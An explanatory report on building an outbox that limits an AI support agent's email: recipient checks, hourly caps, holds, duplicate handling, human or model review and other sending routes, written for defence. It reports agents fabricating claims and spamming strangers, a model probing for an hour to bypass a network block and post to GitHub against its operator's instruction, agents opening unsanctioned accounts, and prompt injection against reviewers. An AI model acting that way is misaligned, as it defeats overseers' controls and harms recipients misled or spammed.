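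An agent that can choose the recipient can do nearly as much harm as one that holds the key. If hijacked, it could send a customer's order history to a stranger through the approved route. The Redpanda gateway addresses the same problem in a share-trading demonstration that Akidau and colleagues describe. The agent asks for a portfolio without naming a client, and the gateway fills in the client from the agent's login. An outbox can similarly fill in the address when the agent replies to an email. Nylas advises taking the address from the original message, so that instructions hidden in the email can't make the agent add another recipient.

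That leaves two gaps. Nylas' method accepts the address in the original email's "From" or "Reply-To" field, both of which the sender fills in. Moore (2004) warns in the internet standard *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* that senders can easily forge return addresses. Someone could pose as a customer, ask about her order and receive the answer. The outbox should therefore compare the reply address with the one on the order and pass the draft to staff if the two differ. The agent can also edit customer records, so a hijacked agent could change the address on file before replying. The outbox could keep its own copy of the addresses and ignore any change until the customer confirms it from her old address.

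For messages that aren't replies, such as delivery notices, the outbox needs an allow-list, which is a list of the only recipients it may send to. It has to check hidden recipients against this list too. Mail servers deliver to the addresses in a separate list called the envelope, which includes Bcc recipients who don't appear in the visible To and Cc lines. An outbox that checks only the To line would let a hidden copy through. Nylas' sample preview function has a related flaw because it shows the person inspecting a message only the To line.

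Nylas' own servers can also block recipients. According to *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts*, the blocking rules cover the To, Cc, Bcc and envelope addresses. But a condition that a recipient "is not" at a certain domain is true only if none of the recipients is there. A rule to block any message whose recipient "is not" at an approved domain would therefore let through a message to one approved customer and one stranger. Allowing only one recipient per message solves this, and it makes the caps more reliable because every message then reaches only one person. Moore recommends the same limit for automatic replies, mainly to prevent loops and floods of mail.

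Nylas' rules can also limit an agent to sending replies. They identify a reply by certain fields in the message, so the outbox should write those fields itself. Otherwise an agent could label a new message as a reply.

### Caps per hour and per person

In the earlier example, the shop's agent sent 20 wrong emails a minute for 15 minutes, 300 in all. With a cap of 30 emails in any hour, at most 30 would have reached customers. The cap would also have alerted staff when the agent reached it after 90 seconds, whereas they took 10 minutes to notice the problem themselves. If they still needed 5 minutes to decide, they could have stopped the agent after 6.5 minutes instead of 15.

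The cap has to apply to any 60-minute period rather than each clock hour. If the count resets at ten o'clock, the agent could send 30 messages just before ten and 30 more just after. Nylas advises resetting the count on a fixed clock, although its sample code uses a rolling window.

The outbox needs both an hourly and a daily cap. With only a daily cap of 200, an agent sending 20 emails a minute could send all 200 in ten minutes. An hourly cap of 30 alone would let it send 360 during a 12-hour night when nobody was watching. Nylas' servers enforce only a daily cap, and Nylas tells customers to add the hourly one in their own code. It suggests starting with 50 emails an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, but only 5 an hour on the first day. These are rules of thumb, and a shop should base its own caps on its normal traffic. The caps should cover all agents together, including sub-agents.

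A cap on messages per person limits reply loops. Suppose the agent answers a customer's out-of-office message, her mail program replies automatically and the agent answers again. She could receive all 30 messages allowed that hour. A limit of three a day would end the loop sooner. It would also protect someone from a flood of replies if an attacker forged their address on a hundred emails to the shop. Moore's standard recommends sending the same absence notice to the same person no more than once every seven days. That would be too strict for a support conversation but suits a notice that the shop is closed.

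Caps also delay legitimate mail. If the shop needs to send 60 replies an hour during a sale, a cap of 30 makes the queue grow by 30 every hour. The outbox should keep the extra drafts and alert staff, who can raise the cap. A stop has to freeze the queued drafts too. Otherwise, the 270 wrong emails still queued in the example would go out at 30 an hour for nine hours.

### The 20-minute hold

With a 20-minute hold, none of the 300 wrong emails go out if staff stop the agent and freeze the queue after 15 minutes. The table shows how many wrong emails reach customers, including any sent after the stop.

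| Control | Staff stop the agent after 15 minutes | After 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 900 |
| Cap of 200 a day | 200 | 200 |
| Cap of 30 in any hour | 30 | 30 |
| 20-minute hold | 0 | 500 |
| 20-minute hold, but the stop doesn't freeze the queue | 300 | 900 |
| Cap of 30 in any hour and 20-minute hold | 0 | 30 |

In every row but the fifth, the stop freezes everything still in the outbox. The shop should use both the hold and the cap, because the hold works best when staff react quickly and the cap limits the harm when they don't.

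The hold also delays every legitimate message by 20 minutes. A customer asking about a toaster probably won't notice, but one who needs five replies from the agent will wait an extra 100 minutes, and live chat would be impossible. After closing time, when staff take longer to react and few customers expect an answer, the shop could hold replies until someone arrives in the morning.

A hold is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. If the customer writes again before the reply is sent, the outbox can return the draft to the agent to update. AgentMail's *Drafts*, a help page from another company that sells email accounts for agents, describes a similar system where an incoming reply cancels a scheduled follow-up.

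AgentMail's scheduled drafts could serve as the hold, but would be awkward to freeze in an emergency. The help page describes cancelling drafts one at a time, so staff would need a program to list and cancel all 300. The service limits the rate of requests and rejects changes to a draft once sending has started. AgentMail's sample code ignores errors when a cancellation fails, which is reasonable for a follow-up but dangerous in an emergency stop. Staff could stop the messages faster if the shop kept the drafts in its own outbox and checked one stop flag before each send.

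The same AgentMail interface can change a draft's recipients, bring its sending time forward or send it immediately. The agent therefore shouldn't hold a key that permits any of these.

### Labels, replies and complaints

The outbox should fill in the sender's name, for example "Shop support (AI assistant)", and add a line to each email explaining how to reach a person. AgentMail lets an operator set a name and signature that it adds to every message from an inbox. The agent could still introduce itself as "Sarah from returns" in the body of a message. A fixed rule can look for the names of real employees but will miss invented ones.

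A clear label gives customers a reason to question an unlikely promise, and their complaints may alert staff sooner. These complaints have to reach a person. If they arrive only in the agent's inbox, the agent will answer complaints about itself, and nobody will read them after the agent is stopped. Moore recommends that an automatic service put a human maintainer's address in the "From" field and, if it expects replies, use a separate "Reply-To" field to send them to the program. But most customers will press "reply", which will send their complaints to the agent. A conventional mail filter should therefore copy messages that contain words such as "complaint" or "mistake" to staff before the agent sees them.

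The standard also defines a label for other programs to read, an "Auto-Submitted" field that automatic replies should carry. Automatic responders shouldn't answer messages that have it, which would end the out-of-office loop if both programs followed the standard. The standard covers only email, so the shop would have to put its label in the wording of text messages and social media posts.

Nylas recommends giving each agent its own address, so that staff can trace a message to one agent and revoke only that agent's account. The shop can do this and still keep every account's keys in the outbox.

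### Lost confirmations

At 10.20 the outbox passes the reply about the toaster to the mail company, and the connection drops before a confirmation arrives. Either the mail company never received the message, or it sent the message and the confirmation got lost. The outbox can't determine which happened, so the customer may get two copies if it tries again, or none if it doesn't. Adding another confirmation wouldn't help, because that message could get lost too.

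The same problem occurs between email servers. *Duplicate messages and SMTP* (Partridge, 1988) explains that the sending server marks the end of a message with a line containing a single dot, and the receiving server answers with the code 250. If the connection breaks after the receiver has accepted the message but before the code arrives, the sender has to assume that delivery failed, so both servers have a copy to deliver. Partridge suspected that this was the second most common cause of duplicate email on the internet, after mail loops, because many servers spent minutes processing a message before they answered.

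He proposed that the receiver save the message, answer at once and process it later. The sender should wait at least five minutes before giving up. The mail standard now requires receivers to keep the delay before answering short, as the mailing-list post *Re: Processing after the end of DATA* (2010) notes. A shorter delay makes the problem rarer but can't eliminate it. In *duplicate messages*, Eiloart (2008) posted a log from a server that had sent all 1,189 bytes of a message and then timed out waiting for the answer.

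Suppose the shop sends 10,000 messages and gets no confirmation for 20 of them. The mail company sent 12 of those 20 but never received the other 8. If the outbox always retries unconfirmed messages, 12 customers get a duplicate, but if it never retries, 8 customers get nothing.

Attaching a unique key to each request can prevent most of the duplicates. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how a program uses the same key when it retries a request. A server that has already completed the request returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the mail company supports the keys, the outbox can retry all 20 messages. The 8 missing ones go out, and the 12 customers who already had a reply don't get another.

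The key has to stay the same every time the agent tries to send a given message. Sample code in two of Nylas' guides creates a new random key each time the send function runs, so calling the function again for the same message could produce a duplicate. The guide to autonomous agents avoids this by deriving the key from the number of the incoming email. This also helps when the service notifies the agent of the same email twice and the agent writes two replies. In the shop's outbox, using the draft number as the key would prevent duplicates from retries, and a check for an existing reply to the same email would catch the second draft.

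A retry also has to use the saved text. If the agent writes the reply again, the wording will probably change, and the service should reject a request that combines the old key with new text. Nylas returns error 409 in this case. The draft standard uses 422 for changed text and 409 for a request still in progress, so staff who switch mail companies should check what each code means.

Even a well-chosen key has limits:

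- Nylas remembers a key for one hour. If the outbox goes down for two hours and then retries, the customer may get a second copy.
- A second mail company won't recognise a key that the first one received, so switching companies during an outage can also cause duplicates.
- Jena and colleagues warn that a program can't assume a server honours the key unless it knows this in advance.
- The key covers only the step from the outbox to the mail company. The same problem can still occur between the mail company's server and the customer's.
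- A confirmation means that the mail company has accepted the message. The customer's server may still reject it or put it in the spam folder.

A receiving server can remove some duplicates by storing each message's identifier for a while and refusing a second copy. Robert Rosenberg suggested this for servers that accept outgoing mail, and someone whose server did something similar replied in *Re: Proposal for Adjusted DATA Timeout* (2008). The shop can't require its customers' mail companies to do this.

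The outbox therefore needs a third status, "unknown", besides "sent" and "not sent". It can retry unknown messages automatically while the key is valid. Once the key expires, whether to retry depends on the message. A second delivery notice is harmless, but a second discount code may cost the shop money, and someone could be injured if a safety warning never arrives. After a stop, the outbox shouldn't retry any message until staff have looked at it.

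### Existing outbox designs

L3M, a system from Amazon for running many agents, is the design with the strongest formal evidence. In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), agents belong to groups called hubs, and each agent that may write to another hub has its own outbox. The agent can put a letter in the outbox but can't deliver it. A separate party, the postmaster, can deliver letters only to destinations in a person's settings. The system itself adds the sender, time and identifier to each letter, and the agent's send tool has no field for a sender's name.

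L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. One theorem states that an agent without the right permission can't write to an outbox, and another that a party without the postmaster's permission has no authority over deliveries to other hubs. A proof covers every possible input, not just those somebody tested. But each theorem concerns a single check, and Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together without proving it. Their experiments measured how well agents completed computing tasks and did not test the mail system.

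L3M wouldn't give the shop a complete outbox. Its letters go to other agents and registered people, not to public email addresses. Within a hub, an agent with permission can write directly to an inbox, so stopping the postmaster wouldn't stop those letters. L3M merges copies of its own inboxes without losing or inventing letters, so a letter that arrives twice should appear only once. This works because L3M controls both ends. Eisenach and colleagues say that a crash during a call to an outside service can still leave the result uncertain.

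The Redpanda demonstration also separates writing from sending. One agent recommends a trade, but its login doesn't let it place the order. Fixed software sends small orders on and holds large ones for a person to approve. That software uses the agent's own estimate of the order's value, so the agent could avoid approval by giving a false value unless something recalculated it. Akidau and colleagues claim this can't happen because the check runs after the agent has finished, but a later check would still rely on the same estimate. An outbox should therefore count recipients and look for sums of money itself instead of relying on the agent's summary. In the demonstration, another agent then sends the order to the broker, but an outbox should use conventional software for this step.

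The commercial services come closer to what the shop needs because they send ordinary email. According to AgentMail's *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?*, the service's recipient lists apply to every way of sending, including replies, forwards and drafts. But an empty allow-list has no effect, so the agent can write to anyone. A match on one inbox's list also overrides the organisation-wide lists, so if somebody allows an address for one inbox, that inbox can write to it even if the shop has blocked it across the organisation.

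| Design | What it enforces | What the shop would have to add | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | Who may write to an outbox, who may deliver, and the sender's identity | A connection to public email and content checks | Proofs of individual checks, but no mail experiments |
| Redpanda | Which message channels and tools each agent may use | The outbox itself | A demonstration by the vendor, without measurements of delay or cost |
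| Nylas | Daily cap, blocked recipients and a record of each decision | Hourly cap, hold and fixed reply recipients | The vendor's documentation |
| AgentMail | Permitted recipients, sender's name and scheduled sending | A fast way to freeze every waiting draft | The vendor's documentation |

Neither Nylas nor AgentMail gives figures for how many wrong messages its controls have stopped, so the shop has to collect its own evidence. Nylas recommends running the agent without sending anything and comparing at least 100 of its replies with what a person would have approved. This is a sensible start, but 100 is a small sample. An agent that gets 3% of its replies wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At 300 replies a day, that agent would make about nine mistakes.

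### Failures, urgent messages and corrections

If the outbox fails, all of the agents' mail stops. The drafts are safe on disk, but customers get no replies until staff repair the outbox. A second copy of the outbox would reduce this risk, but the two copies must share one count of messages sent and lock each draft while sending it. Otherwise each could send 30 messages an hour, and both might send the same draft.

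The outbox is also a valuable target, because whoever controls it can write to every customer in the shop's name. The shop should keep the program small and install nothing else on its machine. A daily cap on the mail company's servers is a useful backup. It still applies if an intruder takes over the outbox, as long as the outbox's key can't change the cap.

Some messages can't wait 20 minutes. If a customer writes that her kettle is smoking, she needs to be told right away to unplug it. The shop can prepare a fixed safety message that the outbox sends without a hold, but only to the person who wrote in. The agent can request this message but can't change its wording, so at worst it sends the message to people who don't need it. The outbox should also alert staff, who can phone the customer or write from their own accounts. Those accounts shouldn't depend on the outbox, or a stop would keep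 staff from writing to anyone.

After a stop, staff have to correct the messages that were already sent. With the hourly cap alone, 30 wrong emails have reached customers and 270 are still in the outbox. If each correction takes four minutes to check and write, 30 corrections take two hours, while 300 would have taken 20 hours. Staff can delete the 270 drafts, but any customer who was waiting for an answer still needs one, so the outbox should list the customer emails that still need a reply.

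People should write the corrections, because the agent may repeat its mistake. They should send them from their own accounts, because the agent has already used up the outbox's hourly allowance. They should first correct messages that could cause injury or that disclosed personal data. Each correction should explain what was wrong, what is true, and who to phone. If the wrong email promised a refund, the correction has to wait until someone with authority over refunds decides whether the shop will honour it.

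Customers whose messages have the status "unknown" need a correction too. It could begin "You may have received an email from us this morning", which makes sense whether or not the first message arrived. If the agent sent one customer's details to someone else, the shop has to tell that customer, who won't appear in the outbox's list of recipients. The outbox should save the full text of every message as well as the addresses, so that staff can identify her.

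## Reviewing messages before they are sent

An outbox can use fixed rules to check who will receive a message, what links it contains and how many others have gone out that hour. A person or another model has to read the draft to judge whether it is true and whether the recipient wants it.

### The AI Village emails

Sage, a non-profit organisation, runs AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and email account. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four of them tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. Most of the emails contained factual errors. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

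The emails to charities promoted a tool one agent had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned the tool down twice. One agent then told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until the agents were writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. One agent had both the refusal and the supposed validation in its notes. In the emails about a puzzle game, agents invented usage figures and testimonials from teachers. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie. Most agents wrote accurately about the game at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails, so an operator who read only the first five would probably have trusted the agents.

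On 22 December, Sage told the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a project page with an AI-written summary of events. On Christmas Day, one of them emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent found Pike's address in the public records of a software project and sent the email about six minutes later, without human review. It then checked that its "Sent" folder had gone from 58 messages to 59.

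Pike posted a furious response. The developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." On 26 December Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, changed the agents' prompt to forbid emails to anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and the agents ended their campaigns. Later that day he also banned comments and code contributions on GitHub. An outbox that accepts only replies could have enforced the email rule without relying on the prompt, although the agents could still have opened webmail accounts through their browsers.

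Willison considers the agents' mistakes inevitable and objects more to letting them write to strangers without human review. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. The Pike email supports this view, because it described Pike's work fairly accurately and a reviewer who checked only the facts would have approved it.

Binksmith replied that Sage wants to find out how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that the agents need contact with the outside world for this. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt when the agents started writing to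 charities.

These are good reasons to let agents contact a venue or a supplier, but they don't explain why nobody read the emails first. Sage could have reviewed the emails and still learned what the agents tried to send by saving every draft, including the rejected ones. Review would have slowed the agents down, and Sage would have learned less about how people react to unvetted mail, but the recipients had never agreed to take part in that experiment.

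### Four review policies

The kitchen-appliance shop could have staff approve every message or only the risky ones, have a second model review the drafts, or let the agent send freely within limits.

| Policy | What it catches | What it misses | What the reviewer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | False claims, bad promises and unwanted messages, if the reviewer is attentive | Errors the reviewer lacks the time or records to check | The message being answered, the order, the shop's policy, the exact draft and recipient, and the consequences of sending it |
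| Approve by risk | The same errors, but only in the messages selected | Errors in messages that look routine | The same, plus the reason for selecting the message |
| Second model reviews | Conflicts with the records or policy it receives, and leaked personal data | Errors that both models make, and doubtful cases of permission | The same records, with the customer's words marked as untrusted |
| Send freely within limits | Messages that break a fixed rule | Every wrong message within the limits | Sent messages, totals and complaints, usually afterwards |

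Reviewers can't judge a reply without the message it answers. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle gave off smoke and asks whether she can use it again now that it has cooled. The agent drafts "Yes, that should be fine." The draft looks harmless on its own but is dangerous as an answer to her question. Reviewers also need to know what else will happen when the message goes out. If an email accepting a return also triggers a £40 refund and a courier booking, the approval screen should show both.

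The approval screen should show the full message without an extra click. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a June 2026 test in which ChatGPT offered "Allow" and "Deny" buttons, but the reviewer had to click "Details" to read the exact email. A hurried user could easily approve a message without reading it.

AgentMail's *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* points out that requiring approval is ineffective if the agent can send messages without it. Even an agent that can only write drafts may have permission to revise them, so the shop should lock each draft when a reviewer opens it. Otherwise, the agent could change the text after the reviewer reads it but before it is sent.

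Approval by risk requires someone to define risk in advance. ChatGPT offers a choice between "Always ask", "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The shop could write more specific rules for its outbox, which would hold for review any message that mentions money, safety or legal action, and any message to someone who hasn't written first. A single thank-you email to a developer looks low-risk, and only the last rule would have held it. Staff should also read a random sample of the messages that the rules let through, to find out what the rules miss.

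The best-documented second reviewer is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a separate model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. The model also doesn't see the web pages, files and other material the agent has read, because they may contain hidden instructions.

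An email reviewer can't work under the last restriction, because it needs the customer's message to judge the reply, and that message may contain a prompt injection. The shop can limit the damage by giving the reviewer no tools and allowing it only to pass a draft or hold it for staff. A successful injection could get a bad draft sent, but couldn't make the reviewer do anything else.

In Anthropic's tests, the second model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The shop's reviewer could make the same mistake by approving a refund under a policy rule that doesn't cover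 it.

Letting an agent send messages without review relies on the outbox's caps, hold time and list of permitted recipients. AgentMail suggests copying a person in on every email, which helps staff notice problems, but the customer receives the message at the same time. Sending without review suits messages that do little harm when they are wrong.

### Reviewing 200 messages a day

Suppose the shop's agent writes 200 messages a day, 10 of them harmful, and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing them all takes one person about 6.7 hours, nearly a full working day. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful messages, 2 are still sent each day.

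Now suppose the outbox selects the 40 riskiest messages, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Reviewing them takes 80 minutes. With less to read, the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful messages, so 0.8 of the 8 get through on average. The 2 harmful messages that nobody reviewed also go out, for a total of 2.8.

The result depends mostly on how well the outbox picks out harmful messages. If the 40 it selected included only 5 of the harmful ones, 5.5 would get through. If it chose the 40 at random, they would include 2 harmful ones on average, and 8.2 would get through. Catch rates matter too. If reviewers catch 80% under both policies, reviewing the riskiest 40 lets 3.6 through, compared with 2 for reviewing all 200. But if they catch 90% when reviewing the 40, and fatigue brings their catch rate for all 200 below 72%, reviewing everything lets more through and takes five times as long.

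Counting messages also treats every harm as equal. If each of the 8 high-risk messages would cost the shop £500 and each of the other 2 would cost £20, full review leaves an expected loss of £808 a day, compared with £440 for reviewing only the riskiest 40. The shop could also use some of the time saved to review more carefully. Spending five minutes on each of the 40 messages would take 3.3 hours and give the reviewer time to look up the order and the policy.

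If a second model reviewed these messages as accurately as Anthropic's reviewed coding actions, it would miss 1.7 of the 10 harmful messages and wrongly hold about one harmless message. Staff would spend less than 20 minutes a day checking the messages it held. That would be better than either human policy, but nobody has shown that the error rates would be the same for email as for code.

### Evidence on habitual approval

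Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer of the shop's 200 messages would approve 190 of them, or 95%.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

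If the shop's reviewer did as badly as the testers, catching 17% of harmful messages among the first 50 and 5% after that, reviewing all 200 messages would let about 9.2 of the 10 harmful ones through, and reviewing only the riskiest 40 would let through about 8.6. Neither policy would help much, and the 80% and 90% in the example would be far too optimistic.

Reviewers may do better with email. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Most people can judge a short email more easily than a command, and they may care more about a message that goes out in their name. The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and an email draft may be closer to a plan than to a command, although some users probably reject plans because they want something else. But a reply that misstates the returns policy looks just like a correct one, whereas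 the commands in the study were clearly dangerous. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

Its usage data also suggest that people may turn off permission requests if they are asked too often. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off entirely. The shop's staff might similarly look for a way to bypass review if they had to approve 200 messages a day.

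The Wire by Acutus, an AI-written news site, provides a rougher measure of hurried review. Landymore reports in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* that the site's articles go through a five-step editorial process with one human step, and that the whole process takes a median of 44 seconds. The figure comes from an investigation by Model Republic, a publication of the advocacy group The Midas Project. At 240 words a minute, a person could read about 175 words in that time, which is less than most news articles. That is enough to read a short email, but not to look up an order as well.

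The 44 seconds apply to the site's articles, not its outgoing emails. There is no published count of the errors the process missed. One outgoing email, from a "Michael Chen", invited Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to a written interview, but Model Republic's web searches found no reporter of that name. A reviewer who saw only the questions in that email would have missed the false identity, so the approval screen should also show the sender's name.

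The shop can measure its own reviewers by repeating Anthropic's method. Each month, a manager could put 20 harmful test drafts in the queue, each with a mark that only the outbox can read and that stops it from sending the draft. A reviewer who catches 16 has a measured catch rate of 80%, though with so few drafts the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Several months of results would narrow that range and show whether the rate drops late in the day.

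### Unattended sending in consumer assistants

In August 2026, 9to5Google reported that Claude could write and send Gmail replies, and that users could let it do so without approving each message. By default, Claude asked first. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* described many worried comments from users. An AI-generated OECD entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, classed the feature as a hazard, with no reported harm.

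The default has since become less cautious. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that in this mode Claude can send email without asking, unless an automated check flags the message or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". To approve every email, users can switch to manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

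The strongest reason to let an agent send messages without approval is that it saves time. In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) complains that email constantly diverts him from interesting work. He sees plenty of scope for an agent to take over much of it, although the idea also worries him. An assistant that stops for approval can't finish a task while its user is asleep or in a meeting. Most personal email is also low-risk. If the assistant accepts the wrong lunch date, its user can apologise and choose another. If people approve requests without reading them, asking for approval adds little protection, and an automated check may catch more.

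But Anthropic's safety advice is more cautious than its new default. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the company's guide to its agent for office work, recommends manual approval where mistakes would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages. It also advises against scheduled tasks that send messages, because nobody is watching when they run. The user remains responsible for whatever Claude sends.

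The shop has less reason than a private user to let messages go out without review. A private user mostly writes to people who know them and will forgive an odd message, while the shop's customers may act on a wrong answer about a refund or a smoking kettle. The shop could reasonably send receipts and delivery notices without review, since their wording is fixed and the facts come straight from the order. A second model could check all other replies, and staff could read those selected by that model or the outbox's risk rules.

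## How messages leave by other routes

### The Slack and GitHub case

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that published its results on the open internet after its operators had told it to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and staff were testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a way to reduce the number of steps. It then submitted its results as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, on the public site GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions ask entrants to do.

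Both instructions were genuine: nobody had planted a command in the benchmark's rules, so a filter for prompt injection would have had nothing to find. The operator's instruction conflicted with those rules, and the model followed the rules. The kitchen-appliance shop's agent could easily meet the same conflict if staff tell it to write to suppliers only through the outbox, but a supplier's returns page has instructions to report faulty kettles on a web form. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though it doesn't say that forgetting caused this post.

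A network restriction should have kept the model off GitHub whichever instruction it followed, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step, so their runs would have made the restriction look stronger than it was. Monitoring might have caught the attempt during that hour, because an agent that keeps trying to reach a blocked destination usually leaves a trail of refused connections. A burst of them should alert someone.

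OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record-setting submissions cite it, including one from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, during a test by the company Prime Intellect. Closing a pull request only marks it as rejected, and even deleting it wouldn't have stopped the people already using the idea. The disclosure here was a useful research result. If the shop's agent posted a customer's order history, the shop could take the post down but couldn't find everyone who had copied it.

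OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged the failures the safeguards missed to be low-severity, but it gives no figures.

### Why one open route is enough

An outbox limits only the messages that pass through it. If the shop's agent sends its wrong messages through a chat service, the cap and the hold don't apply, and freezing the outbox's queue doesn't stop them.

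Taking away an agent's mailbox password doesn't stop it from sending email through another account. After AI Village's agents sent strangers unsolicited thank-you emails, Willison first thought the operators should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of adding a rule to their prompt. Then he realised that an agent with an open browser could register for free webmail, so the operators needed the rule as well. The shop can do better by not giving its support agent an open browser, since the agent doesn't need one.

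Agents have obtained new accounts in practice. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* describes a test that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In the test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a software package, so it got one from a free provider. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

An agent can also misuse an account it is supposed to have. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. In one test, someone allowed to chat with the agent told it to message a third person. All four agents did so within three attempts, although they were designed on the assumption that they only reply to people who write to them. The researchers repeated the test on two of the agents with a stronger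 model, GPT-5.5. OpenClaw no longer sent the message, but IronClaw, whose developers prioritized security, still did.

### An inventory of routes

To find the other routes, staff can check whether using each of the agent's tools and accounts could cause a person to read or hear something. The table lists the main kinds of route.

| Route | Control that closes or watches it | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
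| Other messaging accounts, including texts, chat and webmail | Move the shop's own credentials into the outbox and block all other messaging sites | Instant answers in live chat |
| Public posts and code comments | Give the agent read-only access and send its posts through the outbox | Quick replies to public complaints and fault reports |
| Web forms | Have a fixed program submit approved forms, using order numbers and set options instead of free text | Enquiries to new suppliers and unusual claims |
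| Calendar invitations | Let the agent propose a time and have the outbox send the invitation | Booking a repair visit in one step |
| Shared documents | Keep the agent's files where outsiders can't open them, and turn off its power to share or comment | Working on a document with a supplier |
| Tools that notify people as a side effect | Turn the notices off, or hold and count the actions that trigger them | Immediate confirmation of refunds and bookings |
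| Other agents | Restrict what agents can pass to each other, log it, and give every agent the same limits on contacting people | Flexible division of work between agents |
| People asked to pass a message on | Require staff to submit the text to the outbox as a draft | Quick favours from colleagues |

Messages sent as a side effect are easy to overlook because the tool that triggers them may not have "send" or "message" in its name. A refund may cause the payment company to email the customer, and a courier booking may trigger a text message. If the agent refunds 300 orders by mistake, 300 people may get an email that never passed through the outbox. Staff can find these notices by using each tool once on a test customer whose mailbox and phone belong to the shop, then recording what arrives.

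Free-text fields turn many ordinary tools into messaging tools. A courier's booking form might have a box for a note to the recipient, which the agent could use to promise a refund. Replacing the box with a fixed list of notes, such as "leave with a neighbour", closes that route and still lets the agent book deliveries.

No software can fully close the last route in the table. The agent might write to a colleague, "Please tell Mrs Jones that her kettle is safe to use." A helpful colleague would do it, and Mrs Jones would get the advice from someone she trusts, without a label saying an AI wrote it. The shop can require staff to send such messages through the outbox, but it has to rely on them to remember.

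A support agent needs only a few of these routes, so the shop can close most of them with little disruption to the agent's work. Closing them would be more disruptive for an agent that answers fault reports on a public software project. Its operator could keep the public comments but send them through the outbox, and close every other route.

### The AISI tests

The NCSC's advice on stopping agents followed tests in which agents used several of these routes to reach real people. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, had asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI deliberately allowed the agents onto the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block hacking attempts.

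In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough at best, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

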